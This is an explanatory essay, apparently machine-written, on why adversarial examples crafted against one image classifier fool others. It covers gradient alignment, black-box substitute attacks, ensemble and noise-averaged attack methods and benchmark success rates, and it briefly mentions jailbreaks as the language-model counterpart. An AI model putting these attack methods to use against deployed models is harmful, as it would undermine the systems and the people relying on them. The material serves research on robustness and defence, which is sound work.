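# Why adversarial attacks transfer between AI models and magic tricks between people

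## What it means for an attack or a trick to transfer

Since 2013, researchers have known how to alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet an AI model that recognises pictures gives it the wrong label. The altered photograph often fools other models too, including ones its maker never used. Magicians rely on something similar when they develop a trick on some spectators and then perform it for a theatre full of strangers, nearly all of whom it fools. In both cases the deception *transfers*, meaning that it works on a victim other than the one its maker developed it on.

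### The terms on the machine side

An image classifier is a model that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after a change invisible to the human eye. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also requires that the altered input still look like a valid one to a human, a condition that most of this research takes for granted.

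The *perturbation* is the altered picture minus the original. Attackers usually keep its size under a fixed limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) describes measuring that size by counting the changed pixels, by taking the largest change to any single pixel, or by computing an overall distance between the two pictures. The largest single change is a common choice. If x is the original picture and δ the perturbation, the adversarial example is x + δ, and a limit of ε on the largest change means that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) states ε in pixel values from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8 a pixel of brightness 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The panda's perturbation was about as large as the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

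Unlike random noise, a perturbation is designed to make a model err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", compared the two on handwritten digits. When random noise made the digits almost unreadable to a person, about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed for a particular classifier, reduced that classifier's accuracy to zero. Attackers typically compute a perturbation using the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. They need the model's internal numbers to calculate the gradient exactly.

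The attacker does this work on the *source model*, which some papers call the surrogate or the substitute, and then tries the result on the *target model*. If someone computes the panda perturbation on GoogLeNet and then tries the altered picture on another company's classifier, GoogLeNet is the source and the other classifier is the target.

An *untargeted attack* counts as a success if the model gives any wrong answer, so a panda may turn into a gibbon or a bucket. A *targeted attack* has to produce one chosen wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues altered a set of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every one of them an ostrich. (The word "target" does double duty here. An untargeted attack still has a target model.)

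The counterpart for language models is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a model may decline a plain request for help with forging a prescription but comply when the request is reworded. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, defines a jailbreak by its purpose of getting around restrictions on a model's output. The size limit does not apply neatly to text, because a pixel can change by one step in 255, while a word either changes or stays the same. A jailbreak also need not look like the original request at all.

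### Universal and transferable

An attack is *universal* if one fixed change works on many inputs, such as pictures or requests. It is *transferable* if it works on models other than the one it was developed on. These properties are easy to confuse, but an attack can have either one without the other.

Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, all label the same 100 photographs correctly. An attacker who can see inside only A prepares three attacks. Two of them, pattern P and pattern Q, are each a single perturbation that the attacker adds to every photograph. For the third, the tailored attack, the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each photograph, and none of these works on any other photograph.

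| Attack | Photographs that fool A (source) | Of these, also fool B | Transfer rate to B | Of these, also fool C | Transfer rate to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern P (one perturbation for all) | 90 | 9 | 9/90 = 10% | 18 | 18/90 = 20% |
| Tailored (one perturbation per photograph) | 80 | 60 | 60/80 = 75% | 40 | 40/80 = 50% |
| Pattern Q (one perturbation for all) | 80 | 56 | 56/80 = 70% | 48 | 48/80 = 60% |

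*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the *transfer rate* as the share of attacks successful on the source model that also succeed on the target model. In the table, pattern P is universal but hardly transfers, the tailored attack transfers well but isn't universal, and pattern Q is universal and transfers well. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) calls this last combination "doubly universal".

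Real attacks tend to fall in between. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation on GoogLeNet that changed no pixel by more than 10 steps out of 255. It changed GoogLeNet's label for 79 percent of the test images, and the labels of five other networks for between 39 and 46 percent. These percentages count all test images, including those whose GoogLeNet label did not change, so they are not transfer rates.

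That kind of mismatch is common, and it matters when comparing studies. Kurakin and colleagues call the ratio in the table the "transfer rate", while Gu and colleagues call it the "fooling rate". Gu and colleagues' glossary also uses "fooling rate" for the share of all images that the target gets wrong. The ratio can also make a weak attack look strong. Suppose an attack fools A on 10 of the 100 photographs, and fools B on 9 of those 10 and on no others. Its transfer rate is 90 percent, although B still labels 91 of the 100 attacked photographs correctly.

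### The first reports

Attacks on learning programs are older than the current kind of neural network. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a perturbation made to fool one network can also fool another. To test whether the exact perturbation was an accident of one network's training, as one would expect, they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves and trained small networks on each, so that some pairs of networks had no training image in common. They then computed the smallest perturbations that made one network misread every test digit.

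A network with the same design that had learned from the other half misread 5.9 percent of these digits. It misread 2.4 percent with random noise of similar size, so the effect was small. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, the error rose to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for noise of that size. A network with a different design that had learned from the same half as the attacked network misread 26 percent of the original adversarial examples and 98 percent of the enlarged ones. In this small experiment, sharing training data increased transfer more than sharing a design did, and larger perturbations transferred much more often than minimal ones.

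A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found that fooled models also tend to give the same wrong answer. They made adversarial digits using a deep network and gave the ones that fooled it to a much simpler classifier. The simple classifier gave the deep network's wrong answer on 54.6 percent of these digits, and on 84.6 percent of the ones it also got wrong. It therefore got about 65 percent of them wrong (54.6 divided by 84.6), which is the transfer rate. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, they would match the deep network's about 11 percent of the time. The two models seem to have shared a weakness, which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed to models learning similar functions when they train on the same task.

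Transfer matters for security because it means an attacker doesn't need to see inside the target. Companies keep the internals of their models secret, which had until then looked like some protection. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a network that the company MetaMind hosted online, without knowing its design or training data. They sent it inputs, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and built adversarial examples on the substitute. MetaMind's network misclassified 84 percent of them. In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) did the same to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using only 800 queries. Amazon's classifier got 96 percent of the adversarial examples wrong, and Google's got 89 percent wrong. The researchers had set up the victim models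 in their own accounts, so nobody was harmed. These attacks still used the target's answers, but an attacker with a good enough source model doesn't need them.

The companion paper also shows that one attack can transfer unevenly to different models. The attack used adversarial digits built on a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights pixels and adds the results. Of two other standard classifiers, a support vector machine misread 91 percent of the digits and a decision tree misread 87 percent. A panel of five different models that decided by vote misread 44 percent. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that researchers were still trying to understand why attacks transfer.

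### Method, effect and misdirection

Magicians distinguish the *method*, which is what the performer secretly does, from the *effect*, which is what the spectator experiences. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the French Drop, in which the magician pretends to pass a coin to the other hand but keeps it in the first. The method is keeping the coin, and the effect is that the coin seems to have vanished when the other hand opens.

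*Misdirection* is anything that keeps the spectator from noticing the method. Kuhn and colleagues quote an earlier definition by the psychologists Peter Lamont and Richard Wiseman, "that which directs the audience toward the effect and away from the method". Many magicians have thought that misdirection works only on attention, as when the performer looks at the empty hand and the audience looks there too. Kuhn and colleagues argue that it can also work on what people remember or how they reason about what they saw. The audience must still notice the effect, so a distraction that makes them miss seeing an object vanish would spoil the trick.

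A magician has to hide the method from the victim of the trick. In an adversarial attack, the victim is the model, but the small perturbation hides the attack from a human bystander.

Otherwise, a magician is in much the same position as Papernot and colleagues attacking MetaMind's network. The magician cannot inspect the spectators' minds, has usually never met them, and needs one routine to fool all of them at once. Magicians cannot test a trick on themselves either, because someone who knows the method does not experience the effect. Earlier audiences take the place of the source model. According to *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* (Camí, 2020), magicians perfected their techniques purely by trial and error and arrived at routines that work for "practically one hundred percent of their audience".

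That figure is a practitioner's judgement rather than a count. The laboratory evidence is thinner than the stage record. In *Magic and cognition*, De Lucas and Duñabeitia (2026) found 55 experimental studies that use magic to examine the mind. Because 40 percent of them came from the United Kingdom, it is fairly unclear how far the findings hold for people elsewhere.

The distinction between universal and transferable also applies to magic tricks. An open hand with its back to the audience can hide a coin or a card, so the same method works for different objects. The hand looks empty to most spectators, but as Camí points out, another magician sees a good place to hide something. The method fails on that magician, whichever object the hand conceals.

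Two tricks that Camí compares suggest that the same deception may work on two people because they evolved the same expectations or because they lack the same knowledge. Seneca knew the cups and balls, in which small balls vanish and reappear under cups, two thousand years ago, and it still fools people. According to Camí, it depends only on expectations about seeing and moving that evolution has built into everyone. In the nineteenth century, the French magician Robert-Houdin amazed theatres by lighting thousands of candles at once. That trick needed an audience that did not know about electricity, and it has dropped out of magic shows. Two AI models can likewise share a design without sharing a history of learning, or the reverse.

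## How aligned gradients carry an attack to another image classifier

To a first approximation, how well an attack carries over depends on the angle between the source and target models' gradients. The share of the damage that carries over falls from nearly all at small angles to none at a right angle.

### The share of the damage that carries over

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Let that sum, w·x, be the score for a wrong answer, which the attacker wants to raise. Adding a perturbation δ to the picture x changes the score by w·δ. If the perturbation may have any overall length up to e, the best choice points the same way as the source model's weights wₛ:

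δ = e·wₛ / |wₛ|

This raises the source's score by e·|wₛ|. It raises the score of a target with weights wₜ by e·(wₛ·wₜ) / |wₛ|. An attacker who could see inside the target would have managed e·|wₜ|. Dividing the one by the other gives the share of the greatest possible damage that the transferred attack does:

share = wₛ·wₜ / (|wₛ|·|wₜ|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights.

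Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the source's weights are (3, 4). With e = 1, the best perturbation against the source is (0.6, 0.8). On a target with weights (4, 3), it raises the score by 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The largest increase possible with a perturbation of that length is 5, so the share is 0.96. On a target with weights (4, −3), it adds 2.4 and subtracts 2.4, so the score doesn't change and the share is 0. An attacker who knew the second target's weights could also raise its score by 5.

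The share of the damage that transfers depends on how the attacker measures the size of the change. Under a limit on the largest change to any one pixel, the best attack raises both pixels by the full amount, because both source weights are positive. This does 1/7 of the greatest possible damage to the target (4, −3), instead of none.

A deep network has no single set of weights that can be used this way, but its loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, changes almost linearly over a small enough region. If g is the gradient of the loss at the original picture, a small perturbation δ changes the loss by about δ·g. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to derive the same cosine, with the two models' gradients in place of their weights. The approximation works for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the loss surface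 curves little.

The attack raises the target's loss by about e·|gₜ|·cos θ, where e is the size of the perturbation, |gₜ| is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is the fraction of the largest possible increase that the attack achieves, so whether the target errs also depends on |gₜ|. A cosine of 0.5 may be enough to fool a target with a large gradient but not one with a small gradient.

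### Three quantities that predict transfer

Demontis and colleagues therefore looked at three quantities. The first is alignment, which is the cosine above. The second is the target's vulnerability, which is the length of its gradient. The third is the variability of the source's loss, which is how much that loss changes when someone retrains the source on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If it changes a lot, an attack built on the source probably exploits something specific to one training run.

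They tested these on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images to train the targets and another 5,900 to train the sources. For each of several learning algorithms, they trained a simple version, constrained to a smooth solution, and a complex version with more freedom to fit its data. The simple versions were harder to fool. They were also better sources on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the source data. Programs that detect malicious Android apps showed the same pattern.

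As expected from the derivation, the better aligned two models' gradients were, the closer the transferred attack's error rate came to that of a direct attack on the target. An attacker can't use this directly, because calculating the cosine requires the target's gradient. The other two quantities are only useful for comparing models trained with the same learning algorithm. For example, the complex logistic regression had the longest gradients, but it was not the easiest classifier to fool.

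Aligned gradients can't explain why attacks built on other models also fooled random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that apply yes-or-no tests to single pixels, so it has no useful gradient. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changed the result by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

### Overlapping adversarial subspaces

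An attack doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. If a fifth of the greatest possible increase in its loss is enough to fool a model, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2 will work. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) calculates how many such directions can be perpendicular to one another. If α is the smallest cosine that suffices, the maximum is 1/α², rounded down, up to the number of pixels, because the squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. With α = 0.2, the maximum is 25. The paper calls the space these directions span an adversarial subspace.

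Two models can share part of such a subspace. Tramèr and colleagues measured the overlap using handwritten digits and perturbations of length 5.

| Pair of networks | Perpendicular directions that fool the source | Of these, also fool the target | Random perturbations from the subspace that fool the source | Random perturbations from the subspace that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
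| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The counts are averages over many digits. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and are more commonly used for images, shared far fewer directions. The perturbations were also large. A perturbation of length 5, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the size of the enlarged perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues used.

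Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image of a digit must move before each model classifies it differently. For two neural networks, the source's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the direction of the attack, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum should therefore cross both. Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations stop just past the source's boundary, which would explain why they rarely transferred while the enlarged ones often did. When the target had been trained on adversarial examples as a defence, the gap grew to 0.63, still much too small to stop a perturbation of length 5.

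The evidence for low-dimensional subspaces beyond images of digits is limited. *PubDef* (2023), a study of defences against transferred attacks, examined 264 adversarial versions of each of three small colour photographs. It found some evidence that a few directions accounted for most of the variation, but only when the source models had been trained to resist attacks.

Two vulnerable models do not always share a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, one linear and one that could also use products of pairs of pixels. Attacks transferred between them more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers then gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The linear classifier could not use this clue, but the other classifier came to depend on it. Both were still easy to fool with a small perturbation, but the perturbation that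 fooled one did not work on the other.

### Strong transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

Aligned gradients don't easily explain why attacks transfer between large classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine between 0.01 and 0.04 for any two networks. Yet between 61 and 95 percent of untargeted attacks built on one network fooled another.

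Part of the answer is that a cosine of 0.02 is less negligible than it looks, since two random directions in a picture with some 150,000 numbers would typically have a cosine of about 0.003. The size of the changes matters too. Liu and colleagues' successful attacks changed pixels by about 23 steps out of 255 (a root-mean-square average). Changes of less than 2 steps were enough to fool the source network, but the other networks still classified at least 84 percent of those pictures correctly. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because with random noise of about 23 steps, the networks were still right on 67 to 86 percent of the pictures.

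The linear approximation is doubtful over such distances. When Liu and colleagues moved one photograph steadily along the gradient of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the answers of ResNet-152, a much deeper one, switched between right and wrong several times. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists large perturbations among the cases where researchers dispute the linear explanation of adversarial examples. To explain transfer, Liu and colleagues instead pointed to the boundaries around the correct label, which nearly coincided across all five networks in the slice of picture space they plotted. The cosine at the original picture is probably best used to judge which attacks will transfer better than others, since it does not predict their success rates.

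### Why transfer can be strong in only one direction

Attacks often transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction, so the models' similarity, which is the same in both directions, can't be all that matters. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found this in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every model in the test classified correctly. Attacks built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7 percent of the photographs, while attacks built on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9 percent.

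VGG-13 and DenseNet-121 are about equally easy to fool, so most of the difference in transfer between them must come from VGG-13 being a poor source of attacks. In the same experiment, attacks from ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 on 58.0 percent of the photographs and DenseNet-121 on 49.2 percent. Attacks from ResNet-101 fooled VGG-13 on 41.6 percent and DenseNet-121 on 46.9 percent. VGG-13's own attacks still fooled its close relative VGG-16 on 90.7 percent of the photographs, so they are not weak in general.

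Wu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the smoothness of the loss. A network's loss has a broad slope, which accurate networks tend to share, and small ripples specific to that network. The gradient at a single point reflects both, so an attacker who follows a rippled source's gradient is partly following noise. The target's ripples matter less because the perturbation moves the picture far enough for them to largely cancel out. Transfer therefore depends on how well the source's exact gradient matches the target's broad slope. Swapping the two models changes both, so transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other.

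To test this, the researchers smoothed the source model's gradient by adding random noise to many copies of a picture, calculating the gradient for each copy, and averaging the results. The more copies they used, the larger the cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the target model's gradient became. For one photograph, they also split ResNet-34's gradient into a part along the averaged direction and a remainder. A small step along either part fooled ResNet-34 itself. Only the averaged direction fooled DenseNet-121, whose answer did not change even after a large step along the remainder.

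Averaging also raised success rates. In a second comparison, which used more attack steps, the success rate of attacks transferred from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 rose from 24.1 to 49.2 percent with averaging. The rate in the other direction rose from 62.2 to 82.2 percent, so the gap shrank only from 38 points to 33. Roughness is part of the reason for the asymmetry, but this kind of smoothing leaves most of it in place.

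The result fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that simple models make better sources of attacks. Wu and colleagues' attacks on handwritten digits succeeded on about 63 percent of images when they came from a network with no hidden layers, and about 30 percent when they came from one with eight. But LeNet, a small early network that classified only 76.9 percent of a set of colour photographs correctly, was a poor source of attacks on more accurate models, probably because its decision boundaries lie in different places from theirs.

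### Why a chosen wrong answer rarely carries over

A classifier gives each label a score and outputs the label with the highest score. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong labels outscores the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen label outscores all 999 others. For a targeted attack to transfer, the target model therefore has to share much more with the source model.

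In Liu and colleagues' experiments, targeted attacks built on one network produced the chosen label on another at most 4 percent of the time. Their plots of slices of picture space suggest that this was partly because different labels lay beyond the correct one in different networks, even though the correct label's region ended in nearly the same place in all five. Each slice also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attacker who moves along only one gradient will usually not reach the chosen label.

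Models share some of their wrong answers, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with digits. When an untargeted attack built on VGG-16 fooled two of the networks, they gave the same wrong label in 13 to 40 percent of cases, far more often than expected by chance with 999 possible wrong labels. But an attacker who picks a wrong label in advance is unlikely to pick one that several models share.

### Why averaging helps

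Averaging several models' gradients preserves the part they share and shrinks the parts private to each model. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and that all the parts are perpendicular. The cosine between two models' gradients is then 1/10. If the attacker averages the gradients of four source models, the shared part keeps its length while the private part shrinks by half, to 1.5. The cosine with a fifth model's gradient rises to about 0.18. As the attacker adds more sources, it approaches a limit of about 0.32, because the target's gradient still has its own private part.

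Averaging the gradient over copies of a picture altered by noise, resizing or shifting works in the same way with one source model. It removes the part of the gradient that depends on the exact pixels, but not a quirk that the source shows on every copy. Averaging over different models can remove such a quirk. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a 2017 contest, makes the argument less mathematically: a picture that fools every model in a group is more likely to fool one outside it.

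Liu and colleagues tested this by building attacks on four of their five networks together and trying them on the fifth. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label on 11 percent of pictures for GoogLeNet, 24 percent for VGG-16, and 38 to 46 percent for the three ResNets, where the sources included the other two ResNets. The perturbations were larger than in the single-source attacks, about 30 steps instead of 23. But single-source attacks enlarged to that size had still succeeded on 5 percent of pictures or less, so the gain came from using several sources. Untargeted attacks built on four networks fooled the fifth on at least 94 percent of pictures, with perturbations of only about 17 steps.

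The two kinds of averaging can be combined. Wu and colleagues built untargeted attacks on three ResNets and counted an attack as successful only if the correct label dropped out of the target model's top five predictions. Adding noisy copies raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 43 to 75.5 percent.

### Success rates under common conditions

The contest report put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100 percent, depending on the models and the data. Many later studies are hard to compare because each chose its own models, perturbation sizes and rival methods. Wang, Ge and colleagues reran more than 100 attacks under one set of conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026). They used 1,000 photographs, let each pixel change by at most 16 steps out of 255, and used ResNet-50 as the source model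 for most attacks. They counted how often each target model gave a wrong answer or, for targeted attacks, the answer the attacker chose.

Their published averages include the source model and five defended models, but the last column below covers only the seven undefended targets. Three of these are convolutional networks, and the other four are vision transformers, such as ViT, or similar models. Vision transformers are a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

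| Untargeted attack | What it does | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step along the gradient | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | ten smaller steps | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | ten steps with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| DIM | momentum and random resizing | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | momentum and gradients from nearby points | 70.8% | 31.9% | 54.6% |
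| MEF | a search for regions where the loss is high and flat | 95.3% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| OPS | gradients from many randomly altered copies | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

The first two rows show that an attack can fit its source too closely. Taking ten steps instead of one raised success on ResNet-50, the source, from 49.2 to 99.6 percent, but lowered it on every other undefended model. Wu and colleagues mostly found the opposite with five larger steps, so the number and size of the steps seem to matter. The best methods in the table all use more than the gradient at a single point, which fits the smoothness explanation.

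Several methods published as improvements did worse than older ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM did worse than the older VMI-FGSM, and some methods that alter the image did worse than DEM, an early method of that kind. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which researchers left out the strongest existing methods or compared their own with a weaker type of attack.

In this test too, combining sources helped. Building the momentum attack on four convolutional networks instead of one raised its average success on the four transformer-type models from 23 to 54 percent. More elaborate ways of combining the same four networks added little. Three came within a point of plain averaging, and a fourth, CWA, reached only 40 percent. OPS reached 95 percent on these models with ResNet-50 as its only source, so enough altered copies of an image can help more than a few extra models.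 Such attacks need many more gradient calculations, and Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report this extra computation.

The benchmark also overturns the older result that targeted attacks from a single source almost never transfer. L2T, which learns at each step which alterations of the image to combine, produced the chosen label on an average of 78 percent of pictures across the seven undefended targets, though on only 41.5 percent for ViT. Liu and colleagues had reached at most 4 percent with larger perturbations. Among other targeted methods, Everywhere Attack averaged 54 percent on the same targets and SU only 5 percent. Against four of the five defences, every targeted attack built on ResNet-50 alone stayed below 4 percent except OPS, which reached 36 to 49 percent.

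These rates may overstate how often an attacker who knows nothing about the target would succeed. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the usual way of testing transfer relies on prior knowledge that such an attacker would not have. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the source and the undefended targets were all trained to sort photographs into the same ImageNet categories, and shared training is one of the things that aligns gradients.

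## How shared training data gives different models the same weaknesses

Before training, two networks with different random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so an attack on one has no particular effect on the other. Training brings the gradients closer together, even when the networks differ in design and learn from different pictures. These networks still learn from the same kind of data, and most explanations of transfer start from that similarity.

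### Alignment after a single training step

Gradients can begin to align before a network has learned anything useful. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained two networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks started from different random weights and received the pictures in different orders. After each training step, BenShmuel computed a perturbation against each network for each of 100 test pictures and measured the angle between the two perturbations.

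Before training, the average angle was close to 90 degrees, as expected for random directions in a picture with 3,072 numbers. After one step, in which each network saw only 128 pictures, the average fell below 40 degrees. The smallest angle among 100,000 pairs of random directions was 85 degrees. Both networks were still right half the time, no better than guessing. One began to improve at the third step and the other at the tenth.

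BenShmuel traces the effect to the first layer, where each unit has one weight for every number in the picture. After the two networks each took a training step on different pictures, the changes to these weights were about 75 degrees apart on average, and perturbations tended to line up with the weights. A likely reason is that each unit's change is a weighted sum of the pictures the network has just seen, and photographs resemble one another in broad ways, such as neighbouring pixels usually having similar colours.

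These angles measure how closely the perturbations align, not how often attacks succeed. BenShmuel also counted an angle of 140 degrees as 40, so two perturbations that lie along nearly the same line may point in opposite directions, and the attack would then not transfer. Still, the result shows that some alignment comes from the general character of the data and the way networks learn, rather than from knowledge of cats and dogs. Training settings also affect alignment. Two pairs of networks that differed only in the size of their training steps reached about the same accuracy, but the angles between their perturbations were very different.

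### Useful patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential explanation of transfer. It argues that data contain patterns that predict the correct label but that people do not notice or use. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so later in training, once a network becomes accurate, it learns these patterns along with visible ones such as ears and tails. Different networks learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses one of them fools all the networks that depend on it.

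Their definitions are simplest with two classes, so let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A *feature* f turns a picture x into a number. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for every picture. A *non-robust feature* is useful, but its average does not stay positive under such an attack.

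Suppose every cat picture contains a faint pattern that adds 0.01 to half of its 3,072 numbers and subtracts 0.01 from the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dog pictures contain the reverse pattern, and everything else varies randomly by about 0.1 per number. No person would see the pattern. But a classifier that adds the numbers the cat pattern raises and subtracts the ones it lowers gets about +31 for cats and −31 for dogs, with random variation of only about 5.5, so it is almost never wrong. An attacker can make it call a cat a dog by changing each number by 0.02, about 5 steps out of 255, which turns the cat pattern into the dog pattern. Any other classifier that depends on the pattern will make the same mistake, and its gradient will point along the same pattern.

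This would explain why attacks transferred between Szegedy and colleagues' networks even when the networks had no training images in common. The two halves of the data contained different images of digits but the same patterns.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real data contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all seemed to have arbitrary labels:

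1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a new class for each training picture and computed a small perturbation that made the network give that class.
3. They labelled the altered picture with the new class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

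The perturbations were tiny, averaging about 2 steps out of 255. If they had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing about real cats and should have been right about 10 percent of the time, but it did much better. The researchers also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs of nine groups of animals.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
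|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with new classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with every class moved on by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet. Of the 203 original ImageNet classes in Restricted ImageNet, 118 are dogs, so a model that always guessed "dog" might do quite well.

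The last row is the strongest evidence. When the new classes are random, a perturbation can make a picture look very slightly more like its new class, in ways a person could also use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that this accounts for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 percent accuracy. But when each class is relabeled as the next one, visible features always point to the wrong answer. If all pictures of dogs have the label "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will call an ordinary dog a frog. The network gave this kind of wrong answer for only 16.2 percent of ordinary pictures and the correct answer for 43.7 percent, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations.

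Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They got a similar accuracy with random classes (62.0 percent) and a lower one with shifted classes (33.4 percent).

To connect the experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the shifted pictures, which contained perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. The better a design did on ordinary pictures after this training, the more often attacks built on the ResNet-50 fooled a network of that design trained on ordinary pictures. The same was true of targeted attacks. Five designs is a small sample, but the explanation predicts this result, because a design that easily learns the ResNet-50's hidden patterns should also depend on them after ordinary training.

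### Attacks that transfer to nothing

Some attacks don't rely on a pattern that models share. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random weights, kept giving the correct answer. These attacks produced the chosen wrong label 98.6 percent of the time on the first network but only 0.8 percent of the time on a newly trained one. Standard attacks of the same size succeeded on the new network 52.1 percent of the time.

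Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted classes. A network trained on the standard attacks classified 23.7 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 2.5 percent for one trained on the non-transferring attacks. The second network had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

A network can also be fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10 percent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large perturbations on this task, but the network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse almost all its answers. The network was robust when training stopped before it had memorised those labels.

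In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all. Because some do, they argued, removing the quirks of individual networks will not make models safe. They added that the attacks that did not transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, as their explanation predicts.

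This reply seems right about transfer. Nakkiran's results refute the idea that every adversarial example uses a useful pattern, but they strengthen the evidence for a link between useful patterns and transfer. They also weaken the original team's claim that networks can rely more on hidden patterns than on visible ones. In Nakkiran's rerun with standard attacks, the network followed the visible shapes on 40.4 percent of ordinary pictures and the hidden patterns on only 23.7 percent. When Nakkiran limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of the largest change, the network followed the hidden patterns slightly more often, so which patterns it relies on more depends on the kind of attack.

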